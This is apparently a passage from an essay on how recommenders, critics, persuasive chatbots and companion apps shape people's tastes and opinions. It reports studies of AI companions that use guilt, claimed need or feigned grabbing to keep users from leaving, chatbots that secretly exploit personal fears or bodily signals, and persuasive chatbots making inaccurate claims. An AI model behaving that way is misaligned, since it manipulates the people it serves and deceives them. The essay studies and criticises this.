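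That conclusion is too strong for music. The settings ranged from following every recommendation to following none, and if listening narrowed across that whole range, recommendations can't be the only cause. Habit could account for much of it, because 40% of the artists that simulated listeners considered when choosing for themselves were ones they already played a lot. The measure is also odd, because it captures how evenly a person divides her plays among the artists she has played. Someone who plays four favourites equally gets a perfect score, and would seem to become narrower if she tried thirty new artists once each. With one recommender, evenness rose mostly because people redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. These results don't show whether Carol would have found Malian guitar music without her playlist.

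*Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people enjoy a style more as they get used to it, up to a point, and then tire of it. A platform that tests an unfamiliar song for a few weeks and sees little interest can't tell whether the song is bad or listeners need more time. It can also mistake a taste it has built up itself for proof that the music is good. Its predictions may then become very accurate, because its recommendations make them true, while listeners get steadily more bored. Knight finds that a moderately inaccurate recommender can serve people better in the long run, because its mistakes give listeners a break from overplayed music and expose them to unfamiliar music.

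Knight's example is hip-hop, which a recommender in 1978 would have tried on disco fans and dropped after measuring a poor response. But human gatekeepers did nearly the same, and even Black radio stations avoided it for years. Hip-hop had started at parties in the Bronx, which didn't depend on radio. The example therefore supports having many separate routes to new music more than it supports preferring people to software. Such routes still exist. Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, a page for musicians, reports that only 33% of discoveries come from personalized recommendations.

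### What a good critic can do

Neil's side of the argument goes back to David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume begins with the view that nobody's taste can be wrong. On this view, an opinion is true only if it matches a fact outside itself, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about a poem can all be right. Hume grants that this sounds like common sense, but observes that people abandon it when one work is much better than another. He thinks they would rightly laugh at anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.

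So some people must be better judges than others. Hume's good critic has sound sense, delicate perception and practice with the art, has compared many works, and is free of prejudice. The shared verdict of such critics is Hume's standard of taste.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, apart from a hint of leather according to one and a hint of iron according to the other. Everybody mocks them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap, which shows that both men had noticed something really in the wine. He adds that many people who perceive little beauty on their own can enjoy a fine touch once someone points it out.

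The presenter told Neil that two guitars were playing interlocking patterns, and from then on he could hear them both. This influence does well on the test of manner because Neil could check for himself what he was told. Carol's playlists gave her practice, which Hume also valued. She has heard hundreds of these songs, many of them several times, and can tell a dull one from a good one. Whether she has heard enough other music to compare them with depends on how much her playlists differ from what she already likes.

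Even the best critic has limited authority over Carol's taste. Hume thought that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could settle which preference was right, because differences of age and temperament are blameless. A critic can show Carol what she is missing in a string quartet, but can't tell her that she ought to like it more than the guitars.

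### Who gets to be the critic

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that taste makes social inequality look deserved. *Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984) drew on French surveys in which concert-going, museum visits and preferences in music and painting were closely linked to people's level of education and, after that, to their social origin. "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," Bourdieu wrote. In his view, understanding a difficult work takes a kind of code, which people learn at home or at school. Those who learn it at home as children forget that they learned it, so their taste looks like a natural gift, while those who learn it at school seem pedantic.

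If he is right, the authority of Hume's ideal critics is in doubt, because society decides who counts as delicate and unprejudiced and may well pick people with the right upbringing. In his own essay, for example, Hume illustrates an untrained eye by saying that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

Bourdieu's account is compatible with critics having something to teach, since the key in Hume's story was in the barrel whoever the tasters' parents were. But it makes agreement among critics weaker evidence than Hume supposed, because people who had the same education may agree for that reason alone. It also undercuts a common complaint about recommenders, that nobody can see why they choose what they choose. In *Classes and Classifications* (1979), the conclusion to the same book, Bourdieu argues that the habits of perception behind taste work below the level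 of consciousness, so the radio presenter may not know why he loves Malian guitar either.

Carol's streaming service didn't need information about her schooling to recommend a Malian band, which is an advantage over many gatekeepers. But it learned which songs belong together from other people's listening. If that listening follows class lines, its recommendations may too, even if nobody intends it. They can also favour artists who are already successful. The University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* reports an analysis of more than two million tracks, which found no evidence that Spotify's AI was killing Australian music but did find that algorithms help to keep less-established artists from breaking through.

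### The same songs in eight worlds

Most people find music through what others are playing as well as through critics and software. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website called Music Lab to test how much other people's choices matter.

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. These counts all started at zero, so the experiment produced eight separate download histories for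 the same songs among similar audiences.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. In the first experiment, which had 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, which had 7,192, those who could see the download counts saw the songs ranked by popularity.

In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the songs were ranked. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among independent choosers, still mattered somewhat. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up, researchers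 showed some of the 12,207 participants false counts that reversed the true order of popularity. Most songs that only seemed popular became popular, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

Music Lab measured what people tried and kept, which is not quite the same as taste. Half the participants listened to no more than one song, and nobody checked whether they still liked it a year later. But the result is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. A song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another, so thousands of downloads are weak evidence that people would have picked it without one another's influence. Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences".

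This supports the parity view. A crowd can steer people's choices quite arbitrarily through download counts alone, yet nobody thinks a teenager's favourite band is less her own because her friends liked it first. But recommenders learn from what crowds play, so they may pass the crowd's accidental favourites on to listeners like Carol. Also, people in Music Lab could see the counts and discount them, whereas Carol can't see whose listening led the recommender to suggest the Malian band.

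### Payola and Discovery Mode

The complaint in *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025) accuses Spotify of using Discovery Mode to revive payola, the practice of secretly taking payments to push particular songs. According to the complaint, promoters and radio DJs have done this for over a century, and American regulators moved against it in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 2000s.

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets an artist or label mark a song as a priority, which makes Spotify's software more likely to recommend it. Spotify charges no fee in advance but keeps 30% of the recording royalties from plays in the places where the feature operates, according to *Spotify Discovery Mode Beta FAQ*, a help page for musicians. A song that would have earned £100 there now earns £70, so it needs about 43% more plays in those places to break even, unless new fans also seek it out elsewhere. If every rival song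 joins too, the song loses its advantage and Spotify still keeps 30% of those royalties. The House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned Spotify of this kind of "race to the bottom" in a letter while the company was still testing the feature.

Genevieve Capolongo, a subscriber who says she prefers music outside the mainstream, complained in her lawsuit against Spotify that her supposedly personal recommendations were full of Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense" and said in a statement quoted by Rolling Stone India that Discovery Mode doesn't buy plays, doesn't affect playlists compiled by its editors, and is clearly disclosed in the app and on its website. No court has decided who is right. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify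 wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*.

DJs hid payola entirely, while Spotify publishes a list of the places where Discovery Mode applies, including its Radio, Autoplay and Daily Mix features. But everyone who tuned in to a corrupt DJ heard the same record, so a suspicious listener could compare notes with a friend. Carol can't do this in the same way because her mix is unique to her. Capolongo asked the court to make Spotify tell users when commercial considerations had influenced a recommendation, which is the information Carol would need.

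Suppose Carol learns that the Malian band's record company accepted a lower royalty in return for a place in her playlist. She would very likely go on loving the band, because the deal didn't change the music and she has had a year to find out whether she likes it, so her taste passes the disclosure test. The deal matters more for the "Made for Carol" label on the playlist, which gave her a reason to let the song play. She thought the label meant that the song suited her, but the song was chosen partly because of the lower royalty. Neil would have the same complaint if his presenter had taken cash to play those Thursday records.

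### Brown on being one's authentic self

Brown thinks the deeper fault in recommenders would remain even if nobody paid for anything. In his view, authenticity includes at least volitional alignment, which means acting on desires you approve of having, and self-understanding. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but deep down wants to paint, lacks alignment, and she has to realise what she wants before she can fix this.

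Brown's complaint about alignment, that behaviour reveals little about which desires people approve of, also applies to music. A father whose phone plays nursery rhymes on every car journey doesn't want more of them. If someone saves string quartets but plays Abba, her plays alone don't show whether she is failing to become the listener she wants to be or just likes Abba.

Yet Brown thinks recommenders can help with self-understanding. His best example is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". This led her to realise that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them about their own minds give up making up their minds. Brown replies that House still made up her own mind, because she treated the recommendations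 as a question and answered it herself. That seems right, and a good friend's remark can work the same way.

The danger is that the listener misreads the evidence. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose recommender keeps showing her content aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman, and spends less time with her conservative relatives as a result.

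To repair recommenders, Brown proposes that they explain their suggestions and give people more control, for instance by letting people say what they want in ordinary language.

Control would deal with the nursery rhymes. But Brown admits that many people ignore the controls they have now, and better controls might still not help people discover new music. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze, 2025), which describes a Deezer tool that turns written requests into playlists, reports that 80% of searches on Deezer are for a specific song, artist or album, so people mostly ask for what they already know. Carol couldn't have asked for Malian guitar music because she had never heard any, and Brown notes that House was unlikely to request a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which groups of listeners they resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups play. This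 would preserve some of the surprise, provided the recommender described the resemblance accurately.

Brown's case for control therefore depends on his case for explanation. He wants recommenders to specify what "similar" means, so that Farah could see whether her suggestions came from her behaviour or her address, which would have prevented her mistake. Brown concedes that nobody yet knows how to explain the most complex systems in this way. A plausible story made up afterwards would not be enough, because Farah's own theory was also a story of that kind.

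### Do tastes need reasons?

Brown's explanations, such as "You are hearing this because people who play your soul records also play it," give the cause of a recommendation. The radio presenter instead gave Neil a reason to enjoy the song when he said, "Listen to how the second guitar answers the first." Carol needs to know the cause if she wants to learn something about herself, but knowing it wouldn't help her hear the second guitar. The presenter's advice was good whether he chose the record because he loved it or because his producer told him to.

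In Hume's story, two tasters detect iron and leather in a wine, and a key on a leather thong found in the barrel proves them right. Nobody had to know how their palates worked. By that standard, a chatbot that points out a second guitar in a song does the same job as a presenter who points it out, as long as the guitar is there. Giving reasons does make a difference, but it doesn't separate people from machines, since plenty of people recommend music to friends with no more than "you'll love this", and their friends' tastes don't suffer.

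How much justification a taste needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Carol needs no argument to spend her Saturday at a concert, and for that purpose her taste needs far less justification than Martin's opinions, which can be false and which he wants to turn into law. A year of steady enjoyment is also excellent evidence that the music is good for her. It is much weaker evidence that she prefers it to anything else she might have come across, and a critic who has compared a great deal of music can help her judge that better than another fifty similar tracks can. Her service might still treat that year of listening as an instruction and fill all five of her daily mixes with Malian guitar. It would be acting on a preference she enjoys and approves of, but if Knight's model is right, the mixes would eventually put her off the music.

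## Chatbots that tailor persuasion to the individual

Carol's streaming service could only choose among existing songs, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each person it talks to and fit it to whatever information it has about them. Derek, an imaginary retired bus mechanic, lives in a town that will soon vote on a heat network, which would pipe spare heat from the waste incinerator into people's houses. He has no view on it, so he tries a chatbot that the campaign in favour has put online. Twenty minutes later he supports the scheme. When he talks to his neighbour, who used the same chatbot, they find that it gave her quite different reasons.

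How much this should count against Derek's new opinion depends on what the chatbot tailored to him and how much difference the tailoring made.

### What a chatbot can fit its message to

A chatbot that tailors by demographics uses facts such as age, sex, education and party to guess what people like Derek care about. For a man of 68, that might be winter bills. The guess is about a group, and Derek may not be typical of it.

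Psychological targeting fits a message to someone's personality or values, which the system learns from a questionnaire or infers from data such as Facebook likes. The system might stress the risk of boiler failure to an anxious person and the clever engineering to a curious one. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles. Across studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages influenced people more than unmatched ones did.

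A chatbot can also ask Derek what he thinks and why, and then answer his reasons. If he says the council's last big project ran two years late, it can tell him who would build this one. This is the closest of the four to ordinary argument. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which such personalized conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, an effect that lasted two months.

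The newest kind of tailoring uses live bodily signals. A headset or watch can send the chatbot Derek's heart rate or pupil size while he talks, and the chatbot can adjust its tone in response. He has not chosen to share these signals and could hardly hide them if he wanted to.

### Personal facts in a ten-minute debate

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

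The researchers compared every condition with debates between two people who had no personal facts about each other. GPT-4 with such facts raised by 81.2% the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate. GPT-4 without the facts raised those odds by 21.9%, and humans with the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but these last two differences could easily be due to chance.

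The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal facts to people without them, so it combines the effect of personalization with the difference between GPT-4 and a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates personalization. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have done nothing or may have more than doubled the odds. The original article described the difference as significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim in *Author Correction*.

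*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, repeats the misreading. It cites the 81.2% as the effect of personalization and refers to a consensus on its "decisive role".

### Small gains from tailoring, larger ones from training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much bigger study and could detect smaller effects. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

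Hackenburg and colleagues personalized the conversations in three ways. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others were trained on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine more facts about each participant, such as age and party. In the third method, the model drafted several replies, and a second model, given all of this information about the participant, picked the one it predicted would persuade them most. They found that personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5, and no method ever added more than one point.

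Training models to persuade people in general could do much more than personalization. When the second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts without using personal data, open-source models gained 2.32 points. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63, not much more than personalization added. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later training their developer gave them were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

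Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. The errors seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the source of the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. They still matter for authority, because if Derek supports the heat network on the basis of a false figure, he should give up that opinion once the figure is corrected, whether or not the chatbot chose it with him in mind.

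### Donations, shares and advice

Caffier and colleagues tested whether tailoring posts to the reader changes how much people donate. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each saw six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts tailored to a different reader raised less. In the second, each personalized post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and each generic post 11.1%, a relative gain of about 23% but a difference of only about a quarter of a cent.

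Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a larger effect. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss the ranking with a chatbot, and rank the shares again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants it matched its tone to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks and emoji with extraverts. For others it tied its arguments to their job, income, household and values, with lines such as "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Some participants got both treatments and some got neither.

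Matching the tone had no reliable effect. Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and brought their rankings closer to the chatbot's. Even the untailored chatbot knew each person's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the additional changes came from the personal profile. People noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct or trustworthy. Their stated likelihood of investing in each company also shifted no more than it did with the untailored chatbot, so the tailoring may have reordered companies they already rated similarly without making them more willing to invest.

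A single conversation may miss effects that take time to build. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third group's knew nothing about them. All three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent, at about the same rate, so repeated contact explains these changes better than personalization does. (In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues describe, memory did make people more likely to see a companion chatbot as a friend.)

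After the first day, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice than people in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people can find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they know it. However, the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so its instructions to personalize may have been enough to put people off. The gap narrowed during the week, especially for the group that filled in the questionnaire.

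### A chatbot that reads the pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put virtual-reality headsets on 24 people, who each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. The chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. The participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

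Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 53% of those with the signals and 26% of those without. Once people knew, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the researchers found no clear change in the signals' effect on opinions.

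That last contrast is worrying because it suggests that disclosure could make people think less of a persuader without protecting them from it. But the disclosure always came before the third conversation, so people may just have been getting tired of the exercise. The study was also very small, and the chatbot with signals had extra instructions to adapt. It asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which could have made it more persuasive even if it had misread every signal. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but signals from a different person.

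### Why the results conflict

Some of these results seem to disagree only because the researchers compared different things. Salvi's headline figure compares a model with people, while Hackenburg's compares the same model with and without personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar case. In three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues, personalization appeared to be the chatbot's most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received no personalized answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

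A language model's generic message is also hard to improve on. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 was about equally persuasive whether or not it tailored its messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise reports that tailored messages had no advantage over a single generic one. If winter bills are the best argument for the heat network, a good generic leaflet will already mention them, so knowing that Derek is 68 adds little.

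Richer data about individuals might make tailored messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz argue that people who attach little importance to their demographic group won't respond to messages aimed at it, and that personality and moral values are more promising targets. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that their null result leaves this possibility open and expect other experiments to find an effect.

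Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people found political advertisements more persuasive when the text suited their openness to new experience, but people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. In Rahman's experiment, people's views moved toward the chatbot's, but their opinion of the chatbot did not improve.

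Tailoring may also work best on decisions like Rahman's, where several answers are defensible and personal circumstances bear on the choice, but that can't be the whole explanation. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people an invented problem about a city's flood barrier, on which nobody could have a settled view, and an assistant that argued against the experts' recommended budget. For some participants, the assistant said it would explain things through their background and drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Among the assistants with a neutral tone, the one that tailored its explanations this way was less persuasive than the one that didn't.

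Yazan's assistant used people's backgrounds to explain its arguments, whereas Rahman's used people's circumstances to make its conclusion matter to them. Two experiments, one of each kind, are too few to show that this is why the results differ, but the distinction also matters for the moral question.

### The case against personalization as such

Some critics think that personalized persuasion is objectionable in itself. A salesman with a single pitch succeeds only with customers whose weaknesses it happens to fit, whereas a chatbot with information about the listener can find a weakness first and then write a pitch to fit it. People can prepare for the standard tricks because everyone has met them, but they have had no practice in resisting a pitch that was just written for them.

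Tailoring also hides from each person what the chatbot tells others. The campaign's chatbot could tell Derek that the heat network will keep his bills down, and tell his landlord that it will let him raise the rent. Both statements might be true, but Derek would want to know about the second before voting. If the campaign had to print one leaflet for everyone, he would read both. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly argues that a chatbot giving medical advice offers its user a "privately configured" interpretation, and that what it leaves out is harder to inspect than the order of search results.

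People Derek will never meet scrutinize public arguments. If the leaflet gives the wrong cost, an engineer or a reporter may notice, and the correction may reach him. Nobody can answer ten thousand private conversations in which a chatbot makes a slightly different case each time. Losing public scrutiny could be serious, since nearly three in ten claims made by Hackenburg's most persuasive set-up were wrong.

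The last two complaints are strong, but they are mostly about privacy. A chatbot that told everyone the same thing in private would also escape the engineer's scrutiny, at least until somebody published a conversation. Tailoring makes scrutiny more laborious but not impossible, since a campaign could publish a list of every claim its chatbot makes and the kinds of people who hear each one, which would let Derek find the claim about rents.

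### Two messages for Derek

Defenders of personalization can point out that good teachers, doctors and friends also tailor what they say to the listener. A doctor would be doing her job badly if she described a drug's side effects to a frightened ten-year-old in the same words she used with a pharmacist. She might also mention numb fingers first to a violinist, since that side effect would matter most to a violinist. A message written for everyone isn't neutral either, because it suits the reader its writer had in mind, who is often someone like the writer, and other readers have to interpret it for themselves.

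What separates the doctor from a manipulator is the use she makes of what she knows. Suppose the chatbot sends Derek a message that begins, "The network would heat your house with spare heat from the incinerator, and the council expects it to save a typical household £200 a year." It ends, "I think you should vote for it." Between these sentences it inserts one of the following:

- "It works like the heater in the buses you used to repair, which warms the passengers with heat the engine would have wasted."
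- "You told me you lie awake worrying about being a burden to your daughter, and she would have to cope if your boiler failed in January."

Both messages are personalized, and every statement in them may be true. The first fits an explanation to what Derek knows, which also helps him object. He remembers that a bus heater blows cold when the engine is off, so he may ask what happens when the incinerator shuts down for repairs.

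The second targets a weakness in his judgment. It gives him no evidence that heat networks fail less often than boilers, and an opponent of the scheme could use the same fear by telling him that without his own boiler he would have nothing to fall back on and his daughter would have to cope. The worry pushes him toward whichever side mentions it. This is manipulation in the sense used here, because it exploits his weakness and gives him nothing new to judge with.

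Mentioning a fear isn't always wrong. If Derek's daughter really does drive over whenever the heating breaks down, reliability matters more to him than to most voters, and a good friend might say so. But the friend would also tell him how often each system breaks down, and would accept that his boiler was more reliable if the figures showed it.

Rahman's tailored chatbot falls between the two messages. A person's age is relevant to how long she can leave money invested, and the researchers told the chatbot to take its evidence only from the company profiles. But they also had it argue for each of the six possible rankings equally often, regardless of whom it was talking to. When it told someone that a company suited her stage of life, that wasn't evidence of a good fit, because it would have found a similar link for a rival if it had been arguing for that rival. The new rankings therefore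 do badly on the test of manner, even though participants could see that the chatbot was tailoring its advice.

### Does a small average effect answer the objection?

Hackenburg's averages support one claim of the parity view, that personalization does not in general deprive an opinion of its authority. If those averages held in Derek's town, the chatbot would move opinion by 8.93 points with personalization and by 8.5 without it, so about 95% of the change would have happened anyway. Learning that the chatbot had tailored its case would then give Derek only a weak reason to doubt his new opinion. He would have a better reason if he learned that the chatbot was arguing for one side only, or that some of its figures were wrong.

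But this average, like those from the X experiment, may hide large differences between people. One voter in fifty could account for the whole 0.43 points by moving an extra 21.5 points. If the chatbot moved her by finding a fear that would work on her, she has a serious complaint, and the fact that the other forty-nine were unaffected doesn't answer it. The tailoring may also have put some voters off, as the mismatched donation appeals did, and the average would hide that too.

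The experiments also provide little evidence about the tailoring critics fear most. Most gave a model some demographic facts or a stated opinion and let it talk for a few minutes. In the voter experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Only Wei and colleagues had a chatbot respond to feelings people had not disclosed, and they studied 24 people. None measured how much a system could influence someone using months of confidences like those Ruth shared with her chatbot, especially if its owner profited from the result.

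Whether the attempt was wrong also doesn't depend on the size of its effect. A man who tries to frighten his aunt into changing her will has wronged her even if she laughs at him. But if she later changes it for her own reasons, the new will deserves the same respect as any other. Derek could likewise resent the message about his daughter and still be entitled to support the heat network, if he would have come to support it after reading about the buses.

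## Companion AI that creates the desire for itself

The campaign's chatbot tried to make Derek want a heat network, but companion AI can make people want the chatbot itself. Sandra, an imaginary night receptionist at a hotel, installs a companion app to practise her Spanish and names the character Mateo. Within a month she is telling it about her divorce, in English. Eight months later she turns down a pub quiz with her colleagues because she would rather go home and talk to Mateo.

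Real attachments can start just as casually. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old American who began using AI for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025, she and a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude declared their love for each other. She said she had never planned to set up a companion and that "it just kind of happened."

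### How companions produce attachment

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people become attached to AI companions in the way psychologists say children attach to parents. They keep close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. He compares companions with objects, celebrities, pets and humans on seven features that strengthen attachment, and finds that only companions have all seven to some degree. Humans do badly on two of them, being available on demand and not judging. For example, Sandra's companion, Mateo, answers her within seconds at three in the morning, when her friends are asleep.

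Self-disclosure also matters. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by telling each other personal things, and then tell each other more because they are closer. People tell chatbots a great deal, including things they wouldn't tell anyone they know. A companion chatbot can appear to confide in return by inventing a past.

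Memory adds to the desire for a companion AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, describes how remembered conversations give the relationship a history. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that memory may also lead some users to apply the norms of friendship and stop feeling that they are dealing with a stranger.

Claimed feelings work differently, because they give the user someone to look after. De Freitas distinguishes the motive to seek comfort from the motive to give it, and thinks companions engage both. A user who leaves loses a source of comfort and seems to be abandoning a creature in need. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on the user's investment. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Knox,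 Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, add that these relationships have no natural end, and quote a Replika user who realised they would one day be unable to log in and worried about how the chatbot would manage alone.

Not everyone accepts that this is attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that users often sought emotional support from their companions, but expressed distress about the attachment in only two of 72 transcripts. Some of the bond also comes from the users themselves. Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users talk once a week to a plain chatbot not designed as a companion, and from the third week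 the users' view of it grew closer to their view of their own companion.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six companion apps do when someone tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, a hint of something still to come, or a pretence of physically holding the person back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, never used such tactics.

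In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion AI for 15 minutes and received different replies when they said goodbye. Those who got an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, people sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. People also stayed longer than after an ordinary farewell when the chatbot claimed to need them or pretended to grab them by the arm.

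Curiosity and anger accounted for much of the extra conversation, but the researchers detected no effect of enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite; for example, one person suggested talking again after eight that evening, after the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

A recommender that treats time spent as a revealed preference would count these people as wanting to keep talking, though most of them had said twice that they did not. The tactics also do badly on the test of manner, because a companion that claims to need someone after four messages would claim to need anybody. But a few unwanted minutes are very different from the lasting desire Sandra has. Researchers had to follow people for longer to find out whether design can produce that kind of desire.

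### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

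The researchers varied how strongly one model, Llama-3.1-70B, sought a relationship. They added a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the model's internal activations as it processed each conversation. Adding the full vector made the model warm and personal, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims of lived experience, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The five settings were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Prompt instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In tests, users could not remove the vector's effect this way.

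Each person was randomly assigned a setting, a topic (emotional matters or British politics), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100 except the last, which is in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold ones | Over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagingness | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth |
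| Separation distress | 6.0 points higher | Rose in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 points higher | Fell in all groups, faster with warm models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher after four weeks | No clear difference a month after a single session |
| Emotional and social health | 0.00 and 0.04 higher, neither distinguishable from zero | No benefit after four weeks |

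The warm models became about three points less engaging over the month, while people slowly came to like the cold ones more. Separation distress was measured by agreement with a statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Perceived understanding combined how connected people felt to the AI, how much they felt it understood them, and how aware they felt it was of their thoughts and emotions.

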